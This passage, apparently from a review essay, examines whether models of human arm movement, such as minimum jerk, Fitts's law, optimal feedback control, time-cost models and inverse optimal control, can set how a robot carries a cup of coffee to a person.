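*Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025) reviews four decades of research on the law. Researchers have reported it in drawing, walking, eyes following a moving target and crawling bumblebees, but the exponent is often not one-third. It is about two-thirds for the tip of an elephant's trunk and closer to a quarter for fruit-fly larvae. For the human tongue, it varies, or comes close to one-third only when people repeat syllables fast.

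Part of this variation has an explanation. Huh and Sejnowski showed in 2015 that if a hand follows a given curve with as little jerk as possible, the exponent $\beta$ in $v \propto \kappa^{-\beta}$ depends on the shape of the curve:

$$\beta = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2/2}{1+\varphi^2+\varphi^4/15}$$

The number $\varphi$ is how many times the curvature rises and falls in one full turn. An ellipse has two tight ends, so $\varphi$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.33. For a gradual spiral, $\varphi$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is about two-thirds. For a rounded square, $\varphi$ is 4 and $\beta$ is just under 0.2.

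Both regularities therefore seem to follow from minimising jerk. Minimising it between two points gives the bell-shaped speed profile, and minimising it along a fixed curve gives the slowing in bends. An engineer could in principle skip the power law and compute the minimum-jerk timing for whatever path the robot will take.

However, people follow the wider theory only loosely. Cook, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing*, asked 21 autistic and 19 non-autistic adults to trace seven shapes on a tablet. As predicted, the exponent fell from the spiral to the rounded square. On the ellipse, both groups' exponents were close to one-third, at roughly 0.37 and 0.35. On a shape with nested loops, the theory predicts 0.65, but the autistic group averaged 0.51 and the non-autistic group 0.45.

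Suppose a robot follows a path whose radius varies eightfold. An exponent of 0.35 makes the fastest part 2.1 times as fast as the slowest, and 0.37 makes it 2.2 times as fast, a difference that hardly seems worth modelling. For the looped shape, the ratio is about 2.5 for the non-autistic group, 2.9 for the autistic group and 3.9 in theory. Robots seldom need to carry things along looped paths, so the errors in the theory may be tolerable. But across the set of shapes, the autistic participants sped up more on the straights and slowed down more at the corners, so a single "human" exponent averages over people who move differently.

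### How the measurement can mislead

It is surprisingly easy to find an exponent of one-third in a movement that doesn't have one. Researchers usually calculate curvature from recorded positions by

$$\kappa = \frac{|x'y'' - x''y'|}{v^3}$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to time. Speed appears in the denominator, cubed. If $A$ stands for the numerator, the equation rearranges to $v = A^{1/3}\kappa^{-1/3}$, which is true of every movement. The power law adds the claim that $A$ stays constant along the way. An error that makes the speed look too low also makes the curvature look too high, so noise alone can produce something like the expected pattern. Some sceptics have argued on related grounds that the whole law is a statistical illusion.

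Fraser and colleagues checked this with computer-generated ellipses traced at a constant speed, for which the true exponent is zero. When they added random noise to the positions, the usual method (fitting a straight line to the logarithms of speed and curvature) gave exponents approaching one-third. Noise of around 2 mm was enough to distort the result. A standard smoothing filter produced a false one-third even without noise. The methods they recommend, a different filter and a curve fitted to the raw values, avoided the false one-third but didn't recover zero.

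They then applied old and new methods to recordings of 14 people tracing real ellipses. Every combination gave one-third to within 10 per cent, which is good evidence that the law is real, at least in those conditions. But the conditions were favourable, because the ellipses were only 10 cm long and the participants had practised at more than one circuit per second.

The law is least reliable for bigger, slower movements such as carrying a cup. According to Fraser and colleagues, an earlier experiment found it consistently when people drew about 1.5 ellipses per second, but not always at the comfortable pace of about one per second. The cup in the example takes four seconds to go round. *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity* cites work by Schaal and Sternad in which the law's exponent deviated by 30–40 per cent for large ellipses.

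The slowing in bends may be partly a limitation of arms. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes a robot arm following a target that moved round an ellipse at constant speed. The arm kept up when the target was slow. At the highest speed it lagged, cut the ellipse short, and moved with an exponent of about one-third that nobody had programmed. Human muscles and joints may smooth movement in a similar way. If so, the slowing is weak evidence about how anyone would want a cup to travel.

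### What the formulas could fill in

The minimum-jerk model could supply the smoothness that "bring me the coffee" leaves unstated, and a straight path as a first guess when the table is clear. Its decoupled and elliptical versions could determine how the cup rises towards the hand. If an obstacle such as a laptop forces the path to bend, the robot can use the power law to decide where to slow down and roughly by how much, which hardly anyone would think to specify. Neither formula covers the cup's tilt, its distance from the person's face or the direction of its handle.

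Since the pace is missing too, a robot could take the duration from its inherited movement and use a formula only to redistribute the speed within it. This would remove jolts and hesitations picked up from an operator. It suits carrying better than grasping, where some of the operator's slowness is needed.

If a person says "more smoothly" to a robot that is already making a minimum-jerk movement along a straight line, the robot can comply only by taking longer, because no smoother movement covers the same distance in the same time.

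## Speed and care: what sets the pace of a human movement

When people fetch a cup, they set their pace without thinking, slowing down for a small target or a full glass and not dawdling when nothing could go wrong. Motor-control researchers explain this as a balance between the inaccuracy and fatigue of moving fast and the time lost by moving slowly. Their models can supply the duration that the minimum-jerk formula takes as given, and one also describes something close to care. But the models need their own inputs, such as how bad it would be to spill the coffee.

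### Small targets take longer

The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known regularity in 1954. The time $T$ that people need to reach a target of width $W$ at a distance $D$ is roughly

$$T = a + b\log_2\frac{2D}{W}$$

The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in *bits*. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit, and each bit adds $b$ seconds. The constant $a$ is the time that doesn't depend on difficulty. Researchers estimate both constants from recordings, and the values differ between people and between kinds of equipment.

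Suppose $b$ is 0.1 seconds per bit and the cup has to travel 0.4 m. If it can arrive anywhere in a space 10 cm wide, such as an open hand, the difficulty is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. If the space is only 2.5 cm wide, the difficulty is $\log_2 32$, or 5 bits, so the cup should take 0.2 seconds longer. Many researchers now measure difficulty as $\log_2(D/W+1)$ instead, which makes the difference about 1.8 bits. The law is unusually general. Fischer and colleagues, whose mouse recordings came up earlier, list tapping, dragging, joystick control, eye movements and drawing ellipses among the tasks that follow it.

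Fitts's law comes mostly from experiments in which people try to be both quick and accurate. It therefore describes how long a person needs for a movement, which may be less time than they would take if nobody were timing them. For a robot, the law is most useful as a correction that adds a little time when the cup has to fit into a tight space.

### Why accuracy takes time

In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert derived Fitts's law from one assumption about the nervous system. The commands that nerve cells send to muscles are noisy, and stronger commands are noisier. More exactly, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the size of the command, which is why researchers call it *signal-dependent noise*. The argument runs as follows:

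1. A quicker movement needs larger forces. Covering the same distance in half the time takes four times the acceleration.
2. Larger forces need stronger commands, which bring larger random errors.
3. The errors add up over the movement, so the hand ends in a slightly different place on each attempt.
4. For a given duration, the *minimum-variance model* selects the commands that leave the hand's final position least variable. For a given target, it selects the shortest duration that keeps nearly all the end points inside the target.

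The trade-off is easy to calculate if the arm is simplified to a frictionless mass pushed by a force whose errors are independent from moment to moment. The standard deviation of its final position is proportional to $D/\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the distance moved and $T$ is the duration. Halving the duration makes the spread about 1.4 times as wide, and halving the spread takes four times as long. People face a less harsh trade-off. Harris and Wolpert simulated an arm with friction and sluggish muscles, and its movement durations followed Fitts's law.

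The simulated reaches also had the familiar bell-shaped speed profile. When the simulated hand drew ellipses, it slowed in the bends with an exponent of 0.32, very close to the one-third of the power law. The most accurate movements are smooth, even though nothing in the model rewards smoothness directly, because abrupt changes of speed take strong commands, which add noise.

Some of the variation may arise when the brain plans the movement, before noise affects the commands. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* reports brain recordings from monkeys reaching for large and small targets, and the recordings fit this idea.

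Either way, this explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human timing, because many robot arms can return to a point to within a fraction of a millimetre and so have much less reason to slow down for a small target. An engineer could apply the same principle to the robot's own errors, such as its uncertainty about where the person's hand is. The robot would then slow down when it was likely to miss, but by a different amount from a person.

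### Correcting only what matters

The minimum-variance model fixes all its commands before the movement starts, whereas a person carrying coffee keeps making adjustments. *Optimal feedback control* is a theory of those adjustments. Neuroscientists know it mainly from *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, by Todorov and Jordan, gives more of the mathematics. The theory has four steps.

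1. Define a cost on error and effort. In the standard version,

$$C = \sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q_t\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, measured from where it should be, and $u_t$ is the command. For the coffee, the state would include the cup's position, speed and tilt. The matrix $Q_t$ sets how much each kind of error matters at each moment, and $R$ sets how much effort matters.

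2. Estimate the state. Signals from the senses are noisy and arrive late, by 50 milliseconds in Todorov and Jordan's simulations. The controller therefore predicts the state from the commands it has just sent, compares the prediction with the incoming signals, and moves its estimate part of the way towards them. It moves further when the senses are more reliable.

3. Turn the estimate $\hat{x}_t$ into a command by the rule $u_t = -L_t\hat{x}_t$. The matrix $L_t$ contains the strength of the correction for each kind of error. An algorithm finds it by working backwards from the end of the movement.

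4. Repeat until the movement ends. The controller never stores a path to follow.

It follows that the best controller corrects a deviation only if the deviation would make the task go worse. This is called the *minimal intervention principle*. Every correction takes effort and, because stronger commands are noisier, risks adding a new error. Correcting a harmless deviation has no benefit to offset that effort and risk.

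Todorov and Jordan simulated two points that started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. The points stopped close together every time, but the meeting place varied a lot. A handover is similar because the cup and the hand have to meet, but the exact spot hardly matters. In the simulation, though, a single controller moved both points. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two small targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and when the researchers made one of these targets smaller, the path varied less there.

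In the coffee example, the theory implies that the robot should control the cup's tilt tightly and its exact route loosely. $Q_t$ would put a large weight on tilt for the whole trip, but a large weight on position only near the person's hand. If something nudges the cup 3 cm sideways halfway across a clear table, the controller steers to the hand from the cup's new position instead of returning to the original line. If the nudge also tips the cup by five degrees, the controller levels it at once. How strongly the controller should correct a nudge also depends on the surroundings. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares this to steering a boat, where a gust of wind calls for a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea. Likewise, a laptop beside the cup's path calls for a stronger correction.

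This suggests that making the arm follow a precomputed minimum-jerk trajectory exactly is a poor way to be careful, because the arm would use effort correcting harmless deviations. Todorov and Jordan show that when a controller also has to stay close to a planned path, the errors that affect the task generally get worse. The theory also separates "carefully" from "slowly", which a single speed multiplier cannot do. A robot could respond to "carefully" by penalizing tilt more heavily, and slow down only as much as it needs to keep the cup level.

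There is good evidence that people move in roughly this way. Studies of many kinds of movement have found larger variation in the harmless directions. Fischer and colleagues found that versions of the theory that include noise predicted average mouse movements significantly better than minimum jerk did, and the full version also reproduced the differences between attempts. But *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* reports contrary evidence for skilled, rapid movements. Their variation depended more on speed than on what the task required, as if practice had given people a stored trajectory after all. Carrying coffee leaves plenty of time for feedback, so the theory probably describes it better than it describes a well-practised flick of the hand.

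Nothing in the theory makes spilling bad, so somebody has to put that into $Q_t$. Fischer and colleagues also point out that the usual version needs the exact duration in advance, which the minimum-jerk model didn't supply either. One alternative is to penalise distance from the target and effort continuously, with no fixed end. The balance between the two penalties then determines when the arm arrives.

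### What stops people from moving more slowly

If people cared only about accuracy and smoothness, they would take as long as possible over everything. Reza Shadmehr and other researchers proposed that time has a cost of its own, because people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. The simplest version, like the cost function of Zhou and colleagues, adds a fixed price per second, $c$, to the jerk. For a minimum-jerk movement the total is

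$$C(T) = w\,\frac{720D^2}{T^5} + cT$$

The weight $w$ sets how much jerk matters. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, so $-3600wD^2/T^6 + c = 0$, and

$$T = \left(\frac{3600\,wD^2}{c}\right)^{1/6}$$

If the cup is to cover 0.4 m in two seconds, $c/w$ has to be 9 m²/s⁶. The same value then gives durations for other distances:

| Distance | Duration | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.6 s | 0.13 m/s |
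| 0.4 m | 2.0 s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 2.5 s | 0.32 m/s |

Doubling the distance multiplies the duration by $4^{1/6}$, so the trip takes only 26% longer and the cup travels faster on average. Because of the sixth root, the duration is also not very sensitive to errors in $c$. An engineer who sets $c$ twice too high makes the movement only 11% too short, and halving the duration would require a $c$ 64 times as large. A sensible value for $c$ is hard to guess directly, but an engineer can easily choose a duration for one movement and calculate $c/w$ from that.

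The formula above seems to fit people well enough for a default, though it makes short movements somewhat too quick compared with long ones. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to point at targets with an outstretched arm at a comfortable pace, in movements of 5 to 95 degrees. On average, the duration in seconds was about $0.63 + 0.008A$, where $A$ is the angle in degrees. Going from 10 to 20 degrees added 11% to the duration, and going from 40 to 80 degrees added 34%. The formula above adds 26% whenever the angle doubles.

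One reason for the mismatch may be that the price of time isn't constant. In 2016 Bastien Berret and Frédéric Jean devised a way to calculate it from recordings. Moving slightly more slowly saves some effort and costs some time. At the duration a person actually chooses, the saving and the cost must balance, since otherwise a different duration would have been better. So if researchers have a model of effort, each movement reveals the price of a little extra time at its own duration. For reaches, the price rose steeply and then declined, which makes the total cost an S-shaped curve. Berret and colleagues used the same method and described the total by

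$$G(T) = \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{1+(T/\delta)^{\beta}}$$

Across their participants, $\beta$ averaged about 5.5 and $\delta$ about 1.2 seconds. With those values, 2% of the full cost has built up after 0.6 seconds, half after 1.2 seconds and 98% after 2.4 seconds. Taken literally, this means that waiting longer adds almost no further cost, but few people waiting for coffee would be indifferent to a longer delay. Berret and Jean recorded reaches lasting roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so their data provide no direct evidence about the third or fourth second of a slow robot's movement.

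### Whose time, and whose effort

A robot needs a value for $c$, and people differ a great deal. In the experiment by Berret and colleagues, average speeds ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second. Some people were also two to four times as vigorous as others, where *vigour* means how little extra time a person takes for a longer movement. About 72% of the variation in vigour was between people and the rest was between occasions for the same person, so pace seems to be a fairly stable trait. The cost of time tended to rise more steeply for people who said they were easily bored, but proneness to boredom explained only 24% of the variation in steepness. A robot would probably learn someone's pace better by watching them reach for things than from a questionnaire.

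The value of time also depends on the situation. *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007) reports an experiment that rewarded people for hitting a target whose value fell steadily to zero, at either of two rates. Of the 16 participants, 13 did about as well as they could have, given how their accuracy fell with speed. So people can adapt their pace when they know how much reward they will lose by delaying. A robot fetching coffee usually lacks this kind of information and has to guess, for example, whether its user is about to leave for a train.

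Effort affects the pace too, as Bruening, Courter and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, found by measuring the energy that eight people used while making 10 cm reaches. Very quick reaches used a lot of energy, but so did very slow ones, because the body burns energy even at rest. The cheapest duration was 0.66 seconds with nothing added to the hand. In a second experiment, people who could choose their own pace took 0.78 seconds. The team could account for this by assuming that people maximise the net reward per second,

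$$J = \frac{\alpha P - e}{t}$$

where $P$ is the probability of hitting the target, $\alpha$ is the value of success (a different $\alpha$ from the one above), $e$ is the energy used and $t$ is the total time, including the time to react. This formula predicted people's pace much better than energy alone did. The team measured nearly everything in the formula but had to fit $\alpha$ to the durations people chose. For the coffee, too, the value of arriving without a spill would have to come from outside the model.

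Researchers disagree about whether people dislike spending time on a movement, apart from the effort it takes. *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements* describes a model in which noise and effort are enough to explain how long simple pointing movements take. The paper leaves open whether the model can also explain the differences between people and the effect of rewards. *What makes a reach movement effortful?* (Morel, Ulbrich and Gail, 2017) supports the view that time matters. In that study, people chose repeatedly between pairs of arm movements and judged the long-lasting ones more effortful than the short ones. The dispute matters for robots because a dislike of spending time is something like a preference. If human timing mostly reflects noise in the muscles, which is a physical limitation, a robot can learn little from it about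 how long anyone wants to wait.

Even if people really do dislike spending time on a movement, the people in these experiments both made the effort and spent the time. When a robot brings the coffee, the person only waits. The $w$ in the duration formula would have to stand for how much the person dislikes jerky movement near them, and $c$ for how much they dislike waiting. We can estimate these values from recordings of the person's own reaches only if we assume that they want the robot to make the same trade-off.

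### How people carry a full glass

Carrying something that can spill is rather different from pointing or reaching. In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) recorded 15 people moving four transparent plastic glasses between shelves and a scale. Two glasses were full to the brim with water and two had none. The researchers added coins and screws so that one glass of each kind weighed 167 g and the other 667 g, which let them separate the effect of care from that of weight. Each person carried a glass 64 times.

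People consistently took longer to move the full glasses. The median trip with the light glass without water lasted about 1.5 seconds, and the longest trip in the experiment lasted six. The team then trained neural networks on features of the movement such as speed and curvature, each time leaving out one person and testing the network on that person's movements. Using data from either motion-capture markers or a robot's camera, the networks reliably distinguished careful movements from those made without particular care, but they didn't reliably distinguish light glasses from heavy ones.

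The failure with weight fits Bruening and colleagues' finding that adding 3.64 kg to the hand made reaches take only 16% longer, so half a kilogram should make very little difference. People evidently slow down with a full glass because the water is near the rim. A robot that set its pace by weight would carry a heavy paperweight more carefully than a light cup of coffee.

The experiment has some limits as a guide for robots. All the participants worked at the researchers' organisation, and the glasses were either full to the brim or without water, whereas most cups of coffee are in between. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the extra time was needed to avoid a spill and how much was a safety margin.

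But a robot could use this result to find out how much care an object needs. If it has just seen someone carry the cup slowly to the table, it has evidence that the cup is full, even if it can't see the coffee. *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (2021) suggests that a robot could then handle the object with the same care it observed. This should also work for objects that look ordinary. Lastrico and colleagues mention sentimental value as a reason for handling something carefully, and a camera can't detect that from the object alone. The method fails if the robot makes the coffee itself, because it hasn't seen anyone carry the cup.

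People might also read care in a robot's movement. Lastrico and colleagues cite research in which a humanoid robot conveyed an object's weight to observers through the vertical speed of its lifts. This shows that people can use a robot's speed to judge what it is holding, though the research concerned weight, not care. A robot would presumably have to vary its pace to convey care this way, because if it takes four seconds over every object, onlookers can't learn anything from its slowness with a full cup.

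### What a robot would still have to find out

For "bring me the coffee", these models can supply a first guess at the duration, some extra time for a tight fit, and a rule for which errors to correct. The inputs have to come from other sources:

- **The size of the target.** A camera can measure an open hand or the gap between two plates, but the size that matters also depends on the person. Someone with a tremor may need the cup to arrive in exactly the right place.
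- **The cost of spilling.** This depends on how full the cup is, how hot the coffee is, and whether there is a laptop or a tiled floor underneath. The same movement could be fine in one case and reckless in another.
- **The price of waiting.** A user could set it by approving the duration of one trip.

The models also give the robot no reason to keep the cup away from the person's face. Optimal feedback control could include a penalty for bringing the cup too close, but the designer would have to think of it and decide how heavily to weigh it against a quicker delivery.

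Suppose a user has watched the robot carry a half-full cup 0.4 m in two seconds and said the pace was about right. The duration formula then gives 2.5 seconds for a 0.8 m trip. It doesn't give the duration for carrying a brim-full cup over a keyboard, because $w$ would have to be larger and the user's approval of the half-full cup doesn't determine how much larger.

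## Which costs people minimise, and why movement data do not settle it

For the minimum-jerk model and the models of pace, researchers guessed a penalty on jerk, error, effort or time, then compared its predictions with recordings. *Inverse optimal control* instead starts with recorded movements and works back to the cost function they would minimise. A clear answer would help the proposal, because a robot could then take its prior from human data with little guesswork. Several teams have applied this method to arm movements. Their results give the second premise reasonable support, since a short list of costs describes fairly well how the hand moves. But the teams disagree about which costs those are, and the disagreement matters as soon as the load or the arm changes.

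### Working back from a movement to a cost

Researchers usually assume that people minimise a weighted sum of simpler costs, known as a *composite cost*:

$$C = w_1C_1 + w_2C_2 + \dots + w_nC_n$$

For the coffee, $C_1$ might be the jerk of the cup and $C_2$ the energy the arm uses. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate costs. The procedure cannot discover a cost that is missing from the list.
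2. Guess the weights.
3. Compute the movement that minimises $C$, using a model of the arm's lengths and masses.
4. Measure how far this movement is from the recorded one.
5. Adjust the weights and go back to step 3, until no small adjustment reduces the error.

Step 3 is a hard problem in itself, and Berret and colleagues had to solve it about 10,000 times in their 2011 study of 20 people. Step 4 requires a definition of distance between movements, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Step 5 can stop at weights that are better than any similar ones but aren't the best overall.

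The procedure also finds only the ratios between the weights, because doubling every weight doubles $C$ for every movement and leaves the best movement unchanged. The ratios are enough to choose a default, but a prior of the form $e^{-\lambda C}$ also needs $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the robot should favour the default over the alternatives. A related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, can estimate $\lambda$ in principle. It uses the same exponential rule and picks the weights that make the recorded movements most probable compared with others. But the estimate depends on how much people's movements vary, and some of that variation is noise in their muscles, which reveals little about how much the person waiting for coffee would mind a different movement.

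### Pointing at a bar

Berret and colleagues designed their experiment to separate costs that earlier experiments could not. For a reach from one point to another across a table, minimising hand jerk, the variance of the end point or changes in *torque* (the turning force at a joint) produces much the same movement.

So the team left the end point free. Participants sat facing a vertical bar 2.5 m tall, closed their eyes and quickly touched it wherever they liked. They did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. Each candidate cost therefore had to predict the end point as well as the route, so the predictions could differ much more. Minimising hand jerk, for example, predicts that the finger will go to the nearest point on the bar. Although the participants could have touched the bar anywhere within reach, most of them touched much the same region each time they started from a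 given posture.

The team tried eight candidate costs. On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the best-fitting total and smoothness of the joint angles about 35%. Minimising joint acceleration alone made the hand's path bend the wrong way from some postures, minimising energy alone bent it too far the other way, and a mixture got the curvature about right. But the mixture missed the place where people touched the bar by about 8 cm, compared with 5 cm for joint smoothness alone.

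Minimising hand jerk predicted the paths rather badly but did better on timing. The finger's peak speed was between 1.8 and 2.1 times its average speed, and minimum jerk predicts 1.875. Minimising the hand's squared acceleration would give 1.5, and minimising the squared derivative of jerk would give about 2.2. The measured ratio therefore favours minimum jerk over these similar costs. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* (2026) also describes minimum jerk as the most realistic member of this family, though it doesn't reproduce every regularity. For example, Berret's participants spent only 42% of each movement speeding up, while minimum jerk's symmetric speed curve predicts 50%. A robot designer should probably trust the minimum-jerk polynomial more for the timing of a free reach than for its path.

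### Similar movements, different mixtures

Two later experiments found a much smaller role for energy. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016) asked ten people to touch a horizontal surface wherever they liked. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, Oguz, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had 15 people reach for nine target areas from nine postures.

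| Experiment | Energy's share of the cost | Smoothness's share |
|---|---|---|
| Berret and colleagues | 40% | 35% (joints) |
| Vu and colleagues | 16% | 67% (joints) |
| Oguz and colleagues | 15% | 76% (45% joints, 31% hand) |

These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks and the lists of candidates differed. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Berret's result, because it reanalysed Berret's own recordings. Mehrdad's team found that joint acceleration dominated, with a smaller contribution from torque change, whereas Berret's team had found that torque change contributed almost nothing. Mehrdad's team did, however, use a somewhat different list of candidates and let the weights change during each movement.

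Their version fits better, reducing the typical error in the joint angles from 15.4 degrees to 9.6. It also has far more freedom, with a new set of seven weights for every two time steps. An earlier paper by the same team, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows how much this freedom helps. The error was 10.4 degrees with one set of weights and 5.6 with eight sets (56 weights in all). It was still only about 8 degrees on new trials and on a second person, so the extra weights did more than fit the quirks of the original recordings.

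The most encouraging result for the proposal is that one time-varying cost worked for everybody tested. When Mehrdad and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all 15 people and all five postures, the average error for each posture was between 8 and 18 degrees, lower in every case than with the earlier fixed weights, which Berret's team had fitted to individuals. A robot needs something like this shared cost when it has no movement data for a person. But the fit is still loose, because a ten-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand of a 60 cm arm by about 10 cm.

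The composite cost from Oguz and colleagues appears to fit more closely. It predicted the hand's path with an average error of 1.2 cm, compared with 1.9 cm for joint jerk alone and 7.1 cm for energy alone. However, a weighted sum that includes joint jerk should never fit worse than joint jerk alone, so some advantage was guaranteed. The team also aligned the timing of the predicted and recorded movements before measuring the error, so the figures show how well each cost predicts the path but very little about the pace.

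### Costs that agree until the load changes

Vu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in choosing between costs. They measured the largest gap between the predicted and recorded paths of the finger:

| Cost minimised | Average error |
|---|---|
| Composite of all three below | 5.5 cm |
| Kinematic (joint jerk) | 6.2 cm |
| Dynamic (torque change) | 11.4 cm |
| Energetic (mechanical work) | 15.5 cm |

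The first two did not differ significantly. The team also compared them using a standard score that penalises extra parameters, and found that the composite cost was not clearly needed to explain where people's hands went.

The two costs' predictions differed when the team looked at the forces inside the arm. A swinging upper arm pushes and pulls on the forearm, and people can either let these *interaction torques* help the movement or use their muscles to cancel them. Participants mostly let them help, and did so more when they moved faster or wore a weight of 0.4 to 0.8 kg on the forearm. The composite cost reproduced this quite well. The kinematic cost often predicted that the interaction torques would work against the movement, and its error on the team's measure was about eight times as large. So a cost can predict the visible movement well and still be badly wrong about how the arm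 produces it.

A simplified example shows why a roboticist might care. Suppose one researcher thinks that people trade jerk against time, and another thinks that they trade sudden changes of force against time:

$$C_A = w\int (\text{jerk})^2\,dt + cT \qquad C_B = v\int \left(\frac{dF}{dt}\right)^2 dt + cT$$

Treat the arm and cup as a single mass $m$ moving in a straight line without friction. Force is mass times acceleration, so the rate of change of force is $m$ times the jerk, and $C_B$ becomes

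$$C_B = vm^2\int (\text{jerk})^2\,dt + cT$$

If $w = vm^2$, the two costs are identical. They predict the same speed profile and duration for every distance, so no number of recordings with this mass could distinguish them.

The two costs make different predictions when the moving mass changes. Suppose both predict two seconds for the 0.4 m trip with the original mass. The best duration grows with the sixth root of the weight on jerk, as it did in the earlier formula with a fixed weight on time. Doubling the mass makes the weight in $C_B$ four times as large, so the predicted trip takes $4^{1/6}$ times as long, or about 2.5 seconds. $C_A$ still gives two seconds. If a robot arm with eight times the moving mass replaces the human arm, $C_B$ gives four seconds and $C_A$ still gives two. The person waiting for coffee would notice the difference, although both costs fitted the original recordings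 perfectly.

Experiments with added weights can rule out some candidate costs. Bruening and colleagues found that extra weight slows people's reaches, so $C_A$ cannot be exactly right. But that doesn't establish $C_B$, because other costs also predict some slowing, and each new condition rules out only the costs that predict the wrong result for it.

### Whether people are minimising anything

All of this assumes that people's movements are optimal for some cost. *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) argues that the nervous system instead reuses habits that are good enough. It also points out that researchers can't infer a cost from a set of recordings and then use the same recordings to test whether people are optimal. A better test is to change the body and see whether people adjust.

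In their experiments, people pushed with a fixed wrist to steer a cursor to 16 targets. A computer could calculate the cursor's position from the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, which let the team alter what each muscle appeared to do. In one experiment, they made a muscle stop affecting the cursor. Someone saving energy would have stopped using it, but the six participants used it almost three times as much as before, and still did after 768 trials. In another, the team made one muscle's effect on the cursor noisy, and people kept using it as before. The team then temporarily weakened a real muscle. People's use of it rose by 80%, whereas a model that minimised muscle activity predicted a rise of 17%.

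One reply is that an hour or two of practice is very little compared with a lifetime of moving one's own arm. De Rugy and colleagues answer that people learned to hit the targets in that time, so it is odd that they didn't also learn to do it efficiently. A better defence of the proposal is that these experiments concern how people share work between muscles. The wrist didn't move, so the results don't directly concern the path or speed of a hand. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2018) suggests that the two views are compatible, because optimal control may describe well-practised behaviour even if the nervous system produces it by rougher methods.

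A robot designer who only wants to reproduce human movement can accept this and use the cost as a compact description. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to treat the cost as a preference. If people carry cups in a certain way out of habit, their movements are rather weak evidence that they prefer it.

Another worry is that researchers can make optimality fit anything. Berret and colleagues concede that a theory that let the brain combine different goals for each task could explain almost every result and might be impossible to refute. The remedy is to make predictions for new tasks. *Optimal Control Predicts Human Performance on Objects with Internal Degrees of Freedom* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2009) did this for six unfamiliar simulated objects with complex dynamics. A simple trade-off between effort and accuracy accounted for how people learned to handle them, even where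 the behaviour was not intuitive. This is relevant to carrying coffee, which also moves separately from the hand.

The composite costs have a less consistent record. In the experiment by Oguz and colleagues, the best weights changed with the starting posture and the target, so predicting a new reach also requires a rule for choosing the weights. The rule they proposed, based on how uncomfortable the arm's posture is, explained 52% of the variation in the combined share of energy and torque change, after smoothing, but less than 30% for some individuals. A robot that relied on such a rule would be predicting movement from uncertain weights.

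### Taking a human cost to a robot

Even if researchers agreed on one cost for human reaching, that cost would still reflect human muscles, human motor noise and the value people place on their own time. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* (2021) reports that people coordinate a reach differently depending on how heavy the arm is relative to their strength. If the best movement depends on the body even among people, designers need a separate argument for making a robot with motors and metal links move the same way.

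An engineer could use the human cost in two ways. One is to keep the formula but replace the model of the human arm with a model of the robot. The robot then moves as a person would if they had the robot's body and kept their own priorities. This may be efficient, but the cup may no longer move as it would in a human hand. The other is to keep the human arm in the calculation and have the robot trace the resulting hand movement. The cup then moves in a humanlike way, but the original reason for moving it that way is gone, because saving a simulated person's energy doesn't save the robot's.

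Joint smoothness is a good example because it did well in all the fits. Smooth joint motion produces different hand paths on different machines. A robot whose joints slide along straight rails would carry the cup in a straight line, while one that swings from a single hinge would carry it along an arc, even if both moved their joints perfectly smoothly. To get the human path, the engineer has to calculate it for a human arm and have the robot copy it.

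The visible part of the movement is the easiest to transfer. If its motors are strong and fast enough, a robot can reproduce the path and speed profile of a hand, whichever cost the person was minimising. But the justification for copying the movement then has to be that people find it natural or prefer it, and no longer that it is optimal.

The accuracy term in a human cost function applies partly to a robot. The person needs the cup to reach their hand with the coffee still in it, whoever or whatever carries it, so the robot's cost function should include that requirement. The robot should slow down according to its own errors rather than human motor noise.

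The goal of minimising muscle effort shouldn't transfer to robots at all. Someone waiting for coffee has no obvious stake in how much energy their own arm would have used, and little stake in how much the robot uses unless its battery runs out before it finishes. Habits may be even less relevant than energy savings. *How might humans learn to use muscles?* notes that infants make millions of trial-and-error movements before they become proficient, whereas engineers can often model a robot and calculate its controls. Some features of human movement may therefore be left over from how people learn, and a robot doesn't need them unless people like to see them.

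The robot's own effort could still serve as a tie-breaker. Many robot arms can carry a cup along the same path at the same speed with the elbow in different positions. If the person doesn't care where the elbow goes, and it stays clear of them, the robot can choose the position that uses the least energy.

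## Whether observers see movement that follows human regularities as natural

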